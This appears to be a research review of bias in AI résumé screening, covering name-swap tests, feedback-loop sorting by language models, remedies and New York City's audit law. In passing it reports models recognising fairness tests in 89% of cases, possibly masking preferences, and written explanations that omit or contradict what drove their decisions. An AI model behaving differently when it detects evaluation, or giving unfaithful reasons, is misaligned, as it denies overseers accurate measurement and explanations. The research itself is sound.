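GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names. Its preference was about as large as that of the large employers in Kline and his co-authors' experiment. Nine of the other 13 models significantly favoured Black names, or seven after a correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested for sex differences favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women the most, by 5.80 points.

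Gao and his co-authors interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, probably caused by changes in the training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. The direction among newer models is fairly clear, but the claim about the older generation rests on one model, GPT-3.5. Gaebler's team also tested GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women and minorities. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and they gave it different tasks. Gaebler's team asked it to rate a long application to teach, while Gao's team asked for a one-word answer about a short profile. It is therefore risky to describe even a single model as biased toward one group without saying what the task was.

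GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, which gives the gap of 2.12 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Its net gap of 3 percentage points implies that roughly 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name.

### How much the test decides the result

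Lukk (2026) proposed that the format of the question explains some of these disagreements. In a test on charitable aid, models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates.

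The reversal did not appear. The researchers had planned 36 comparisons between White applicants and other groups, of which about two would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% cut-off. After they corrected for this, none was significant. These are the main results for hiring:

| Change | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black name instead of White name, rating | +0.047 points out of 5 | 0.002 to 0.092 |
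| Black name instead of White name, yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Black name instead of White name, ranking (larger follow-up) | +0.008 places | −0.044 to 0.060 |
| First place in the list of candidates, ranking | +0.11 places | 0.03 to 0.18 |

Being listed first helped a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race on rankings was 0.049. But the estimates are too imprecise to establish that order matters more than race. The wording of the instructions had no detectable effect. At first, new wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect was −0.01. The study's title therefore overstates its results, which show a modest effect of list order and no demonstrated effect of wording or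 answer format.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models shown several identical résumés under different names tied the candidates every time. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so a tie doesn't reveal whether a model is suppressing a racial preference. When the candidates' qualifications varied as well, the models described the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time, which makes this version the better guide to ordinary screening.

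The study can't rule out small biases. When the researchers planted a disparity of 0.50 places in the triage rankings, their method estimated it at 0.48, but it could not reliably detect planted disparities of 0.05 or 0.10. In lending and triage, a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study could have gone undetected.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models with six answer formats, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They found little or no bias from names that signalled race, ethnicity or Indian caste. As in the previous study, when a model compared two candidates, swapping their order could change which one it chose. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did.

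The choice of comparison can also mislead. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a nameless version. One model scored an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. A researcher who tested only the Black name against the nameless résumé would have reported a racial penalty, even though a White name also lowered the score.

The wording of the job advertisement may have more influence than that of the instructions. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small models and found that they gave women lower scores when advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and gave non-White candidates lower scores when advertisements asked for a "seamless cultural fit". However, the prompts stated each candidate's sex or race outright, which real résumés rarely do, and the "competitive" advertisements were also for different jobs.

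### Whether the models choose better candidates

A program that scored résumés at random would show no bias toward any name, but no employer should use it because it ignores qualifications. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, therefore tested whether models can recognise the better of two candidates. For each real job advertisement, they used language models to write a résumé that met every requirement. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones, so that they knew which résumé in each pair was better. The tested models could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

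| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |

The ranges cover résumés written by two different models. Refusals to choose made up 93% of GPT-4o-mini's errors across all pairs, so its first-column results, which are little better than a coin toss, are misleading. Llama 3.1 8B picked the worse candidate in 65% of its errors, which does more harm than a refusal if nobody reviews the result. Newer and larger models generally did better, and stronger ones have come out since.

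The researchers also gave the models pairs of equally qualified applicants, where the right answer was to decline to choose. Most models chose someone in more than 10% of these pairs, sometimes giving an invented reason such as "better formatting". When an award or club membership made race and sex explicit, models wrongly preferred a White man in 14% of the relevant pairs, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. When models had to choose, they selected White men least often, although GPT-5 treated the groups almost equally.

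These scores are probably too high. On real résumés from the online forum Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points. The test also defines the better candidate as the one who lists more of the advertised qualifications, not the one who would perform better in the job.

### Unstable summaries and unreliable reasons

Some employers use a language model to summarise applicants before a person or another model scores them. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, generated nearly a million summaries with four models, giving each résumé eight names that signalled different combinations of race and sex. Three sentences of each summary stated facts about the applicant's experience, and a fourth assessed how well they suited the job. The facts changed little with the name. The assessments were also similar on average, but occasionally the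 same applicant was described as having "the ability to direct staff" under one name and a record of "staff management" under another.

The researchers then asked two models to score applicants from 1 to 10. They counted how often the eight versions of one applicant received scores at least two points apart:

| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
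| Only the sentence of assessment | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Scores based on the résumé differed systematically by race. When scores were based only on the assessment, that pattern largely disappeared, but individual scores became much less stable. Comparing average scores by group would not reveal this instability. Scores based on the whole summary were almost as stable as those based on the résumé, so an employer can avoid most of the instability by including the facts with the assessment.

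The name may not be the main cause of the changes that Nghiem and colleagues describe as a violation of counterfactual fairness. Between 72% and 88% of the assessments that changed a lot with a new name also changed a lot when the model ran again with the same name. An employer can therefore find most of these cases without knowing anyone's race or sex, by running the model twice with the same name, and can have a person assess any applicant whose results differ.

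Reading a model's explanation is a poor way to detect bias. Karvonen and Marks examined the written reasoning of models that were accepting Black and female candidates at higher rates. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any explanation that mentioned race or sex. They also checked 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed, and its explanations mentioned neither. Roy's team also found that models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions.

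Bias can also affect how closely a system examines someone without changing the outcome. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated hiring committees in which several copies of a model played roles such as recruiter and technical lead. They recorded about 311,000 cases, including each member's private assessment and requests for further investigation. A career gap made the simulated members more suspicious even when it barely changed hiring rates. Averaged over all the signals tested, measures of unequal treatment during the process were 2.7 to 4.7 times as high as measures of unequal outcomes. The exact ratios mean little because they depend on how the researchers put very different measures on one scale. The simulated members never carried out the investigations they requested, but in a real company extra scrutiny could delay an application or turn up a reason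 to reject it.

### Instructions and internal edits

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, from a short reminder about the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. When the prompt contained just a résumé and a request for a decision, the instructions nearly eliminated racial gaps. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture.

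Adding material from Meta's careers page brought the gaps back. Mistral Small 24B's acceptance rate was 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates than for White ones, up from 2 points in the simple test. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The gap remained after the researchers deleted Meta's references to diversity, so those references were not the cause. Gaebler and colleagues had also found that telling GPT-3.5 to follow EEOC guidelines did not remove its preferences.

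Karvonen and Marks's alternative was to edit the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and race or sex often corresponds to a particular direction among them. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on examples that differ in race and average its internal numbers for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, which the researchers rescale to length 1.
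2. Find the midpoint, m, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
3. While the model reads a résumé, move every internal list v to the midpoint:

edited v = v − (v·u − m)u.

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction. For example, if the groups average 1 and 3, the edit sets every position to 2 and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex.

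In four models, this brought every gap below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, which deleting names would not have removed. The edits lowered scores on a general test of knowledge by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Employers also need access to the model's internal numbers, which they don't have if they rent a closed model such as GPT-4o. The experiment covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, and did not test whether the edited models chose better employees.

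Zhao's team got better results from instructions by aiming them at specific faults. For example, they told the simulated committees to require job-relevant evidence before treating a career gap as a risk. This reduced their overall measure of unfairness by 72.3% and changed the hiring rate by only 1.86 percentage points. But part of that measure counts suspicious words, so the instructions may have changed the committees' wording without changing their judgments much.

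### Whether human reviewers correct the model

Many employers have a person make the final decision, which helps only if that person notices and rejects bad recommendations. Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this by having 528 participants screen résumés alongside a simulated language model that preferred some races. According to Kitahara and Yamaguchi, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

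A reviewer who usually agrees with the model corrects little of its bias. Suppose the model recommends the White candidate in 70 of 100 evenly matched pairs, and reviewers follow 90% of its recommendations whichever candidate it prefers. They will choose the White candidate in 63 of those 70 pairs and in 3 of the other 30, or 66 in total. The researchers observed no rate higher than 90%, and people who screen invented applicants may be less careful than recruiters who will work with the person they hire. Still, an employer shouldn't assume that human approval removes a bias without comparing the decisions people make with and without the model's advice.

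### When many employers share a model

Applying to another employer helps a wrongly rejected applicant less if that employer's software makes the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that different models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random guessing would produce. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

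To see what this means for jobseekers, the researchers had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated labour markets with those scores. In the first simulation, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If n firms chose independently at random, the share of applicants with no interview would be

0.75ⁿ,

which is 24% with five firms and 0.3% with 20. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants still got no interviews. For those applicants, 20 firms gave little more chance than five or six independent ones. If every firm had used the same ranking, 75% would have been left out however many firms there were. Some of these people may have been poor candidates for the job, so not every exclusion was a mistake.

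The second simulation gave each firm one vacancy and let applicants choose between offers. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs higher on their own lists, on average, than when firms used different models. The people at the top of the shared ranking received many offers and could take the job they liked best. The average leaves out applicants who weren't hired, who were at least half of the 60 people competing for 30 jobs.

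Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, because the applicants human raters considered strongest were less likely to be hired. They did best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but they were accurate enough to make up for it.

Applying to more firms also helped less when the firms shared a model. When firms chose at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. When all the firms used the same model, that person was only about twice as likely. This helps people who don't have time to send many applications, but someone the model underrates has little chance of making up for it by applying to more firms.

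Kim and her co-authors did not examine race or sex in these markets. But Kline and his co-authors found that racial gaps vary widely between human employers, so a Black applicant rejected by one company may find another that discriminates less. If all those companies adopted the same biased model, the applicant would face the same bias at each one, even if the gap at any single company was too small to attract attention.

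## How learning from early hires creates group differences, 2020 to 2026

A correspondence test evaluates each decision separately, so it can't detect a bias that develops as an employer or a model learns from the results of its earlier choices. Such a bias can arise from early bad luck alone, without prejudice or any difference between the groups.

### One unlucky hire

Suppose 90% of people in each of two groups, A and B, would succeed in a job. An employer who doesn't know this hires one person from each group. The recruit from A succeeds and the recruit from B fails. From then on, the employer hires from whichever group has the better record. A's record drifts down from 100% to about 90% as more recruits arrive. B's record stays at 0 out of 1, so the employer never hires from B again and never learns that the two groups are equally likely to succeed.

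An employer who overrates a group keeps hiring from it and corrects the error as some of those recruits fail, but an employer who underrates a group stops hiring from it and so stops collecting evidence about it. The chance that exactly one of the first two recruits fails is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, so nearly one in five employers who followed this rule would shut out a group after two hires.

The employer can't tell from its own results that anything is wrong, because hiring only from A works just as well as hiring from both groups. If people in B were better, with a 95% success rate, the employer would make about five fewer good hires in every 100 and still not find out.

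The remedy is exploration, which means choosing an option partly to learn about it, not only because it looks best so far. Relying on what already seems to work is called exploitation. If the employer gives 20 later jobs to people from B and 18 succeed, B's record rises to 18 out of 21, or 86%. Exploring did not reduce the number of good hires in this case, but the employer couldn't have known that beforehand. If B's true success rate had been 50%, the same 20 jobs would have produced about ten good hires. Mathematicians call the trade-off between exploration and exploitation a bandit problem, after the gambler who must play several slot machines to learn which one pays best.

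### A résumé screener that explores

In *Hiring as Exploration*, first drafted in 2020, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied how exploration would have affected hiring at a large American firm. They used 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Human recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only 10% of those interviewed were hired. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants and under 5% of hires.

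According to MIT Sloan, the business school, the researchers built three screening programs. The first learned once from past data. The second also predicted who would be hired, but kept updating its data with the results of the interviews it recommended. The third, an "upper confidence bound" (UCB) program, updated in the same way but added a bonus for uncertainty. A simplified version of its rule is

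score = predicted chance of being hired + margin of error.

Suppose the firm has interviewed 400 people with a common background and hired 30% of them, and has interviewed 25 people with an unusual background and hired 28%. The updating program picks the common background. The UCB program first adds a margin for uncertainty to each hiring rate. If the margin is one standard error, it is about 2 percentage points for the common background and 9 for the unusual one, so the program compares 32% with 37% and picks the unusual one. If the hiring rate for the unusual background were still 28% after 400 interviews, its margin would shrink to about 2 points and the program would switch back to the common one.

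The main results compare the second and third programs with the recruiters:

| Who chose the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Updating program | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB program | 24.3% | 27% |

Updating the data was not enough to help under-represented applicants, because the updating program learned only about the kinds of people it already selected. The UCB program interviewed far more Black and Hispanic people, although it had no diversity target. It was slightly worse than the updating program at finding people the firm would hire, because it used some interviews to explore, but it was much better than the recruiters.

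The recruiters, the updating program and the UCB program would all fail the four-fifths rule if Black and Hispanic applicants are treated as one group and everyone else as another. Assuming that Black and Hispanic people were 13% of applicants in the period tested, their selection rate was 0.69 times everyone else's under the recruiters and 0.29 times under the updating program. Under the UCB program, everyone else's selection rate was 0.47 times that of Black and Hispanic applicants.

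### Estimating the results of interviews that never happened

The firm had no hiring outcomes for people its recruiters rejected, so Li and her co-authors estimated the programs' success in three ways.

1. They looked only at people the firm had interviewed. Those with high scores from either program were much more likely to be hired. The recruiters' own preferences had almost no relationship with who was hired, and any relationship was slightly negative.
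2. They gave extra weight to interviewed people who resembled the ones recruiters usually rejected. If recruiters interviewed one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each of those interviewed counted as ten. The 32% and 27% in the table come from this method.
3. They used the fact that the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and that some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters could spot talent that the data missed, people who got past a strict recruiter should have done better than people who got past a lenient one. They did not. Among applicants whose interview depended on which recruiter they got, those with high UCB scores were more likely to be hired, and also more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

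The second method works only if the recruiters had no useful information that the researchers lacked. This is plausible, since the recruiters never met the applicants. But they saw the name of each university, while the researchers recorded only features such as its rank.

A more serious limitation is that "quality" here means that the firm would hire the person and the person would accept, so the programs may have learned the interviewers' biases. Li and colleagues' data on performance ratings and promotions favoured the programs, but this evidence is weak because it covered only a small number of recruits. The programs were also never used in live hiring, so they could learn from an applicant they selected only if a recruiter had interviewed that person too.

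When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the programs' inputs, the UCB program still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. It selected more Asian and fewer White applicants than the version with those inputs. An employer worried about treating applicants differently by race would have good reason to prefer the version without them.

### When knowledge about a group goes out of date

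Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, assume that an employer judges a group accurately only if it has hired from that group recently, whereas in a bandit problem old evidence usually stays useful. Old records become less relevant as staff leave and jobs change.

In their model, the employer sees a noisy signal of each applicant's skill and hires everyone whose expected skill is above a fixed threshold. The more people it hired from a group in the last round, the less noise there is in its signals about that group. If skill follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

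expected skill = signal ÷ (1 + noise variance).

Noise pulls every estimate toward the average, which hurts applicants when the job requires someone well above average. With a threshold of 1, an employer with perfect information hires 16% of a group. With a noise variance of 1 it hires 8%, and with a noise variance of 4 it hires about 1%, although the applicants are equally skilled in all three cases. (If the threshold were below the average, noise would raise the hiring rate instead.)

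For example, suppose 1,000 people from a group apply each year and the noise variance is 50 divided by the number hired from that group the year before. An employer that hired 20 people last year will hire about 31 this year, then 52, and eventually about 116 a year. An employer that hired 10 will hire seven, then two, then nobody. Hiring continues if the employer starts with more than about 12 hires and stops if it starts with fewer. Baek and Makhdoumi proved that their model always has such a threshold when lasting recruitment is possible, so two equally skilled groups can end up with very different hiring rates because the employer initially knew slightly more about one of them.

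Small groups are at a disadvantage because they provide fewer recruits to learn from. With the same rule and 700 applicants, the group needs about 18 recent hires to avoid decline, and the employer eventually hires 9% of the group's applicants instead of 12%. With 500 applicants, hiring falls to zero from any starting point.

In the model, short, drastic interventions work better than long, mild ones. In the example, an employer that normally hires 10 people a year could hire 11 every year for a decade, and the number would still fall to zero when the policy ended. Hiring 20 people in a single year would start a lasting recovery. Bandit models, by contrast, treat 100 hires in one year as equivalent to one hire a year for 100 years. Baek and Makhdoumi also proved that temporarily matching the hiring rate of a successful group always works if lasting recruitment is possible. This agrees with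 Hu and Chen's case for a temporary demographic parity rule, although their model relied on the group's reputation rather than the employer's accuracy.

How far this applies to a real employer depends on how quickly the employer's knowledge becomes outdated, and the model uses an assumed rate, not a measured one. A firm that keeps good records for ten years faces something closer to a bandit problem. More thorough interviews could also reduce the noise without any quota.

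### Four invented groups and 40 jobs

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues asked whether language models create differences between groups in the same way. They adapted a game that psychologists had designed for people, and presented the study at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

The model plays a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. There are 20 jobs, five in each of four categories defined by how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors are high on both, for example, and janitors are low on both. Each game then goes as follows:

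1. The model sees a vacancy for one of the 20 jobs, and learns that one new person from each village has applied.
2. It recommends one of the four.
3. It learns whether the person was a good fit, which earns one point, or not, which earns none.
4. This repeats until the model has filled 40 vacancies, with all earlier results still in view.

Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, so any sequence of choices earns 36 points on average, including one that sorts the villages into different kinds of work. The model isn't given this information. The researchers ran 30 games for each model.

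They measured the sorting with a stratification index. Let p₁ to p₄ be the shares of a village's jobs that fall into each category. The spread of those jobs is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄),

and the index is

2 − the average of H across the villages,

averaged over all the games. A village with equal numbers of jobs in each category has H = 2, and one with all its jobs in a single category has H = 0. The index therefore runs from 0, for no sorting, to 2, for complete segregation.

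| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Fair random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Frontier models of the time, average | 1.39 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each village gets only about ten jobs per game, and ten jobs rarely spread evenly. If each village had one main category and its remaining jobs were spread evenly over the other three, an index of 0.84 would mean that 77% of a village's jobs were in its main category, 1.39 would mean 90%, and 1.83 would mean 98%. The human figure comes from 200 participants in the earlier research.

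### Whether the models learned the bias during the game

Wu and her co-authors used invented names to rule out stereotypes from the training data. To check this, they gave five models single vacancies with no history, 400 for each model and style of prompt. The index for these choices ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. They compared this with a random baseline of 0.25, but that baseline is for 40 choices. With 400, a model equally likely to choose each village would score only about 0.02 by chance. Some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered without reasoning first, may therefore have had slight initial preferences, but these would be much too weak to explain an index above 1.

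When the researchers used real racial groups and jobs associated with them in American stereotypes, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced similarly high scores, between 1.21 and 1.52. The same groups tended to get the same jobs in every game, whereas the pairing varied much more between games with the invented villages. This suggests that the models were mostly reproducing old stereotypes when given real groups.

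The sorting also appeared outside hiring. In one version, the model placed refugees in Canadian cities, choosing among members of four very small peoples from Siberia and the Caucasus, and the index averaged 1.13. In another, it assigned conscripts from four clans to military branches, and the index averaged 1.26. Neither version awarded points, so the sorting does not depend on a visible score.

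Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, found a related effect among individuals. They simulated a workplace of identical AI agents, known only by numbers, each with an 80% chance of success at every task. The agents still came to see one another as suited to particular kinds of work. The study's role stereotyping index averaged about 0.7 when tasks were assigned at random and 0.9 when an AI boss assigned them. If there were four categories of work, this corresponds to a rise in the main category's share of the associations from about half to 65%. The agents belonged to no groups, so this is evidence of typecasting, not of discrimination between groups.

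### Why stronger models sorted people more

Within a family of models, newer and larger versions tended to score higher, even though newer models usually do better on standard tests of bias. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise inferences from past results. A weaker model may choose almost at random, while a stronger one uses the success of two Tufa doctors as a reason to choose a third.

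Other research on exploration only partly supports this explanation. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that reasoning models showed the most promise on exploitation tasks. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, most models explored less well than people in a game about combining elements to discover new ones, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was an exception. The aim of that game was discovery, whereas the aim of the hiring game was to make good hires, and the model had no reason to try a new village while the current one was succeeding. Reasoning models may be able to explore well when their instructions reward it.

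The researchers also tried a version in which exploration could improve results. Each village was best at one category of work, with a 90% success rate, and had rates of 75% to 85% in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the best village for a job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds made no significant difference. However, the test was very hard because it had 16 combinations of village and category. A model that explored evenly would try each one only two or three times in 40 rounds and five times in 80, which is too few to tell a 90% success rate from 75% reliably, let alone from 85%.

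### Remedies the researchers tried

Asking a model to reason step by step before answering reduced the sorting in several settings. The largest reported drop was in Llama 4 Maverick's index, which fell from 1.23 to 0.31 when only 10% of recruits succeeded. But o3, which always reasons before it answers, had the highest index of all.

Raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random, was not a dependable remedy either. This may be because a strong preference shrinks only slightly. If a model gives one of four villages a 97% chance of being chosen and the others 1% each, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the 97% only to about 88%.

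**Lower success rates.** When only 10% of recruits succeeded, models had less reason to stay with one village and tried others. Even so, only GPT-4o without step-by-step reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 with it scored below the random baseline. Employers also can't choose the success rate. When the researchers instead used GPT-4o's own estimates of the share of people who could do each job, which ranged from 6% to 87%, its index rose again to 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

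In the refugee version, giving the models each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while giving them hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. Most models came close to random assignment when given age and education, but the index for Gemini and Claude stayed around 0.7. The index measures only sorting by ethnic group, so a model could score well by sorting people by age instead, which is also a protected trait.

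**Appeals to fairness.** The researchers told models to try to be fair, told them their values included equality and fairness, or described the city as one that values diversity. These prompts sometimes helped, but far less than changing the reward. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer when given the list of values.

**A reward for diversity.** The mayor now paid a bonus for each hire, on top of the point for a good fit:

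bonus = 1 ÷ (1 + number of earlier hires from the same village in that category of job).

Nearly every model then scored below both the random baseline and people offered the same bonus, though Gemini remained biased. The bonus is large enough to outweigh a mistaken estimate. After three Tufa doctors, hiring a fourth is worth 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15 points on average. If a model wrongly estimates that only 30% of Weki would succeed as doctors, its expected score for hiring the first one is still higher, at 0.30 + 1 = 1.30 points. The model therefore hires a Weki and can use the result to start correcting its estimate.

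The mayor's bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates, like the one in Li and her co-authors' UCB program. But it depends only on village and job category, whereas the UCB bonus depends on how uncertain the program's prediction about an applicant is. The researchers found that the mayor's bonus lowered the success rate when each village really was suited to different work. An American employer that rewarded hires by race in this way could also face a claim of disparate treatment.

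### From the game to real hiring

The four applicants in the game differ only in their village, so a model has no other basis for generalising from past results. A résumé would give an employer far more relevant information, and the refugee experiment suggests that this would reduce the sorting but not always end it.

Feedback also arrives much faster in the game than in a company, because the model learns the result of each hire before it makes the next one. An employer that fills 40 jobs a year and reviews recruits after 12 months makes all 40 decisions before it receives the first result, so one early failure has less influence. Many screening systems receive no results and assess each application separately. The game's findings don't apply to those systems unless the employer feeds outcomes back to the model, through retraining or an agent's memory of past hires.

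Stanford HAI, a university research institute, describes data on deployed AI screening tools in which applicants were rejected from every job they applied for more often than would be expected if the decisions were independent. This is consistent with errors shared between employers, but it doesn't show whether any tool had learned from its earlier hires. The game is good evidence that models can learn a bias from early hires, but weak evidence of how often they do so in real hiring. An employer planning to give a model a record of past hires could first run its own version of the game, with realistic résumés and invented outcomes that are equal across groups.

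The 2026 version of the study covered 15 models from six companies, according to Yildirim's (2026) Gizmodo article, *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* lists the newest as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The study does not cover the stronger models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since. Its trend suggests that those models would sort more, but the trend has exceptions. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, although the company released GPT-5.4 about a year later.

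## Laws on measuring algorithmic discrimination, 2021 to 2026

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. The law, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to publish how their hiring software treats different groups. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Several states have since passed their own laws, while the federal government has turned against disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind such audits.

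### What New York City requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

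For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each category's selection rate and its "impact ratio", which is that rate divided by the highest category's, as in the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a category that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These figures come from the department's own invented example:

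| Category | Selected ÷ applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 667/1,390 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 555/1,181 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White applicants | 412/797 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 170/390 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 215/412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 95/226 | 42% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 7/17 | 41% | 0.79 |

The only ratio below 0.80 in the example is for Native American women, so auditing sex and race separately would have missed it. But with only 17 people in the category, selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. The summary must then include the reason for leaving it out, the category's size and its selection rate.

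### What the audits leave out

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, although it could face a discrimination claim under other laws. The audits cover only race and sex, not age or disability, and they don't measure whether the tool finds qualified people.

The scoring rate can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose scores in two groups of equal size follow bell curves, and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation below group A's. About 46% of B and 54% of A score above the overall median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of all candidates, it interviews 8.3% of B and 11.7% of A, and the ratio is 0.70.

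The definition of a tool leaves a larger gap. The rule applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion doesn't need an audit. But the recruiter may have seen the score before forming that opinion, and in the experiment described earlier, people followed a biased model's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

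### What researchers and the comptroller found

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits. By early November 2024 they had found 116, from 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all of that software counts as a tool under the law, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. Wright and colleagues named this situation "null compliance".

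In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, but none of these low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. The earlier study by Wright's team found that 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 independent ratios and each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be.

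Missing data make even the good results hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a category has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x other applicants are of unknown category, then

s ÷ (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x).

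In the city's example, the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%.

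An employer can also publish an audit that contains little evidence about its own hiring. The rule lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if one accepts half of its applicants and another accepts a tenth. If there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. One auditor used a random number generator to produce the scores for invented applicants, so those scores provide no evidence about the tool.

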